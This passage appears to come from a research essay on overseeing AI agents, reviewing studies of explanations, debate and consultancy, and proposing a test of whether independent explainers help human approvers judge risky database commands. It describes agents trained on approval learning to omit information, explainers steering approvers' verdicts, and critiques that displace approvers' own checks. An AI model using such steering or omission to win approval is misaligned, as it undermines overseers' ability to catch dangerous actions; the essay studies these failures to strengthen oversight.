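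Explanations do improve people's decisions in some cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They scored 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation, which was better than the AI's own 60%. With the explanation, they also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, more than with any other kind of support. The explanation probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. An explanation of a database command has to include the evidence needed to check it, because the command itself doesn't.

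*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well people judged the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from a separate fact-checking model, which is close to an independent explainer. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, showing raters only its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right. When it was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

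For the clean-up, this favours showing the approver the billing program's log entry without the explainer's opinion. But the advantage may not last. As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, the evidence then no longer helped, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, made the raters less accurate. A company would have to repeat such a test as its approvers improve.

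### Training explanations on human decisions

Explanations that look good often fail to improve decisions, so a developer might train the explainer on decisions directly. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. They took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write an AI version of each. Three leading models then wrote hints of the form "Look for…", which pointed to features of a post without giving a verdict.

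Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 of these texts. They were right only 51.3% of the time. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts and 41.2% of the AI ones.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to build a simulated reader. A frozen copy of Qwen 3.6 converts a post and a hint into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small networks each use that list to predict the probability that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages their predictions. It correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions about new texts. Because people disagree about the same text, the highest achievable accuracy was an estimated 72.9%. A version given only the posts reached 60.8%, so the simulator had learned something about how hints affect readers.

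The explainer, also a Qwen 3.6 model, then trained by reinforcement learning. Apart from small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model, its reward for a hint was

max(1 + ln q, −5)

where q is the simulator's probability that a reader will answer correctly. A hint with q = 0.9 earns 0.89, one with q = 0.5 earns 0.31, and one with q = 0.1 earns −1.30. Finally, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions, each with hints from one of four explainers. The figures below are estimates that adjust for differences between texts and between participants.

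| Training target for the explainer | Accuracy overall | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by simulated people | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| The same, with a simulator built on a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct verdicts by the explainer itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that another model preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Data from real people clearly made a difference, and one way of training hints beat three others. However, every group had hints, so the experiment does not measure how much better, if at all, people decide with hints than without them.

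### Does this bring back the incentive to persuade?

The reward in this experiment doesn't favour "AI" over "human", but it does depend on which answer the reader reaches. Suppose the explainer gives a post a probability b of being AI-written, and its hint leads a share p of readers to answer "AI". Ignoring the lower limit, its expected reward is

1 + b · ln p + (1 − b) · ln(1 − p)

This is the logarithmic score again, so it is highest when p equals b. The explainer maximizes its expected reward by steering readers until the share who answer "AI" matches the probability it assigns to that answer. If the reward were q, the expected reward would be b · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p), and the explainer would maximize it by pushing every reader towards the likelier answer, even if it assigned that answer a probability of only 51%.

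The data suggest that a hint can steer readers without stating a verdict. The first volunteers judged AI-written posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hint used words associated with machine writing, such as "polished" or "balanced", and 37.3% when it mentioned human traits such as typos. Shu and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. Still, rewarding correct decisions will favour hints that imply the right verdict, whether or not readers learn to judge the posts. If only the verdict mattered, stating it would have worked better, since the version of Qwen trained to give verdicts was right on 85.7% of test posts.

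Applied to clean-ups, this method would reward the explainer when the approver approves safe commands and refuses dangerous ones. This is a much better incentive than the agent's, which is to get everything approved, but it still encourages the explainer to steer the approver, which does harm wherever the answer key is wrong. For example, the approver should refuse all clean-ups with a 0.3 risk, but if the key came from results, most approvals of them would count as correct. An explainer rewarded with q would then earn most by getting all of them approved, and one with the logarithmic reward by getting 70% of them approved. It therefore seems safer to use data on human decisions to test explainers than to train them.

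### One adviser or two

To study steering, other researchers have given advisers an answer to defend. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the advisers could read. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one person, and advisers arguing for a wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. With the AI models available then as advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy, partly because those models argued badly for wrong answers.

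*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate also helped when the advisers were AIs. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies. The most common mistake in consultancies was failing to get the key evidence from the adviser. An approver might similarly never hear about the billing program.

Later results are more mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debates, while a single adviser tended to raise their confidence whether or not they were right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed at about 50% with a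 single adviser. But the debate group started below chance and finished only about 9 points above the single-adviser group, with roughly 100 people in each. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while most others showed no clear gain and some got worse.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. An approver with one explainer is in the same position, except that nobody assigns the explainer a wrong answer to defend. The consultancy figures are therefore better read as a warning about faulty explainers than as a forecast of how well approvers would decide with a working one.

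### The nearest comparisons

No published experiment seems to have compared no explanation, a self-explanation and an independent explanation on the same agent actions. Two studies come close, but they used exam and puzzle answers rather than agent actions.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw the answers in a different form. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the independent explanations.

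| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Solver's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Another model's case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Another model's case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The case for the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers even though a separate model wrote it, because that model was told to defend the answer. Palod and colleagues favour the two-sided version, the only one they credit with a real improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. The solver's own reasoning arguably did as well, since it raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The two-sided version lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group,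 that is only about one standard error. The solver had also not been trained to win these readers' approval.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with weaker models judging stronger ones on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge saw an answer alone, with the solver's defence, with a critique from a second copy of the solver, which was free to agree, or with both. The defence made judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critique to the defence cut wrongful acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left wrongful rejections about the same. A single critique without the defence worked just as well.

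In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. In one of these pairings, Elasky and colleagues found signs of real checking behind 67 to 82% of the judge's correct verdicts when it had no critic, and behind 16 to 31% when it had one. An explainer can therefore replace an approver's own checks without being more reliable than those checks.

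### A direct test

A direct test could build on *ReplayRCA* (2026), in which a model supervises an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or substitutes another action, but it can make only one substitution per run. Both breaking a run that would have succeeded and letting a mistake through count against the supervisor. The test would also need to compare explanations, which *ReplayRCA* does not do.

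For the clean-ups, developers would use practice databases with known dependencies and plant dangerous commands that look like the safe ones. Four groups of approvers would judge the same commands. The first would see only the command, the second would also see the agent's own explanation, and the third would see the command with an independent explanation. The fourth would see the command with only the log entries that the explainer cites, to test whether the explainer's wording adds anything to that evidence.

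The agent and the explainer should read the same files, including the agent's notes, and write explanations of the same length. Otherwise a better result for the explainer might only reflect better access. All approvers should have the same amount of time and the same access to the logs. The self-explanations must also come from an agent that has already been trained on approval, because an agent without that training can't have learned from it what to leave out.

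The researchers would count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, and record approvers' confidence and how often they opened the logs. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful approvals from 50% to 40%, they would need about 385 independent judgements of dangerous commands in each group, or about 770 judgements per group in total if half the commands were dangerous. They would have to tell approvers that half the commands were dangerous, and then reweight the results to the 20 in 100 expected to be dangerous in real use.

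Model approvers would make the test cheaper, but they have their own weaknesses. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges who could investigate for themselves still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts after a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work. Final results should therefore include tests with human approvers if humans will make the real decisions.

A test with fixed commands cannot show whether the agent learns which problems the explainer misses, so a second stage would continue the agent's training under each arrangement and then repeat the count on its new proposals.
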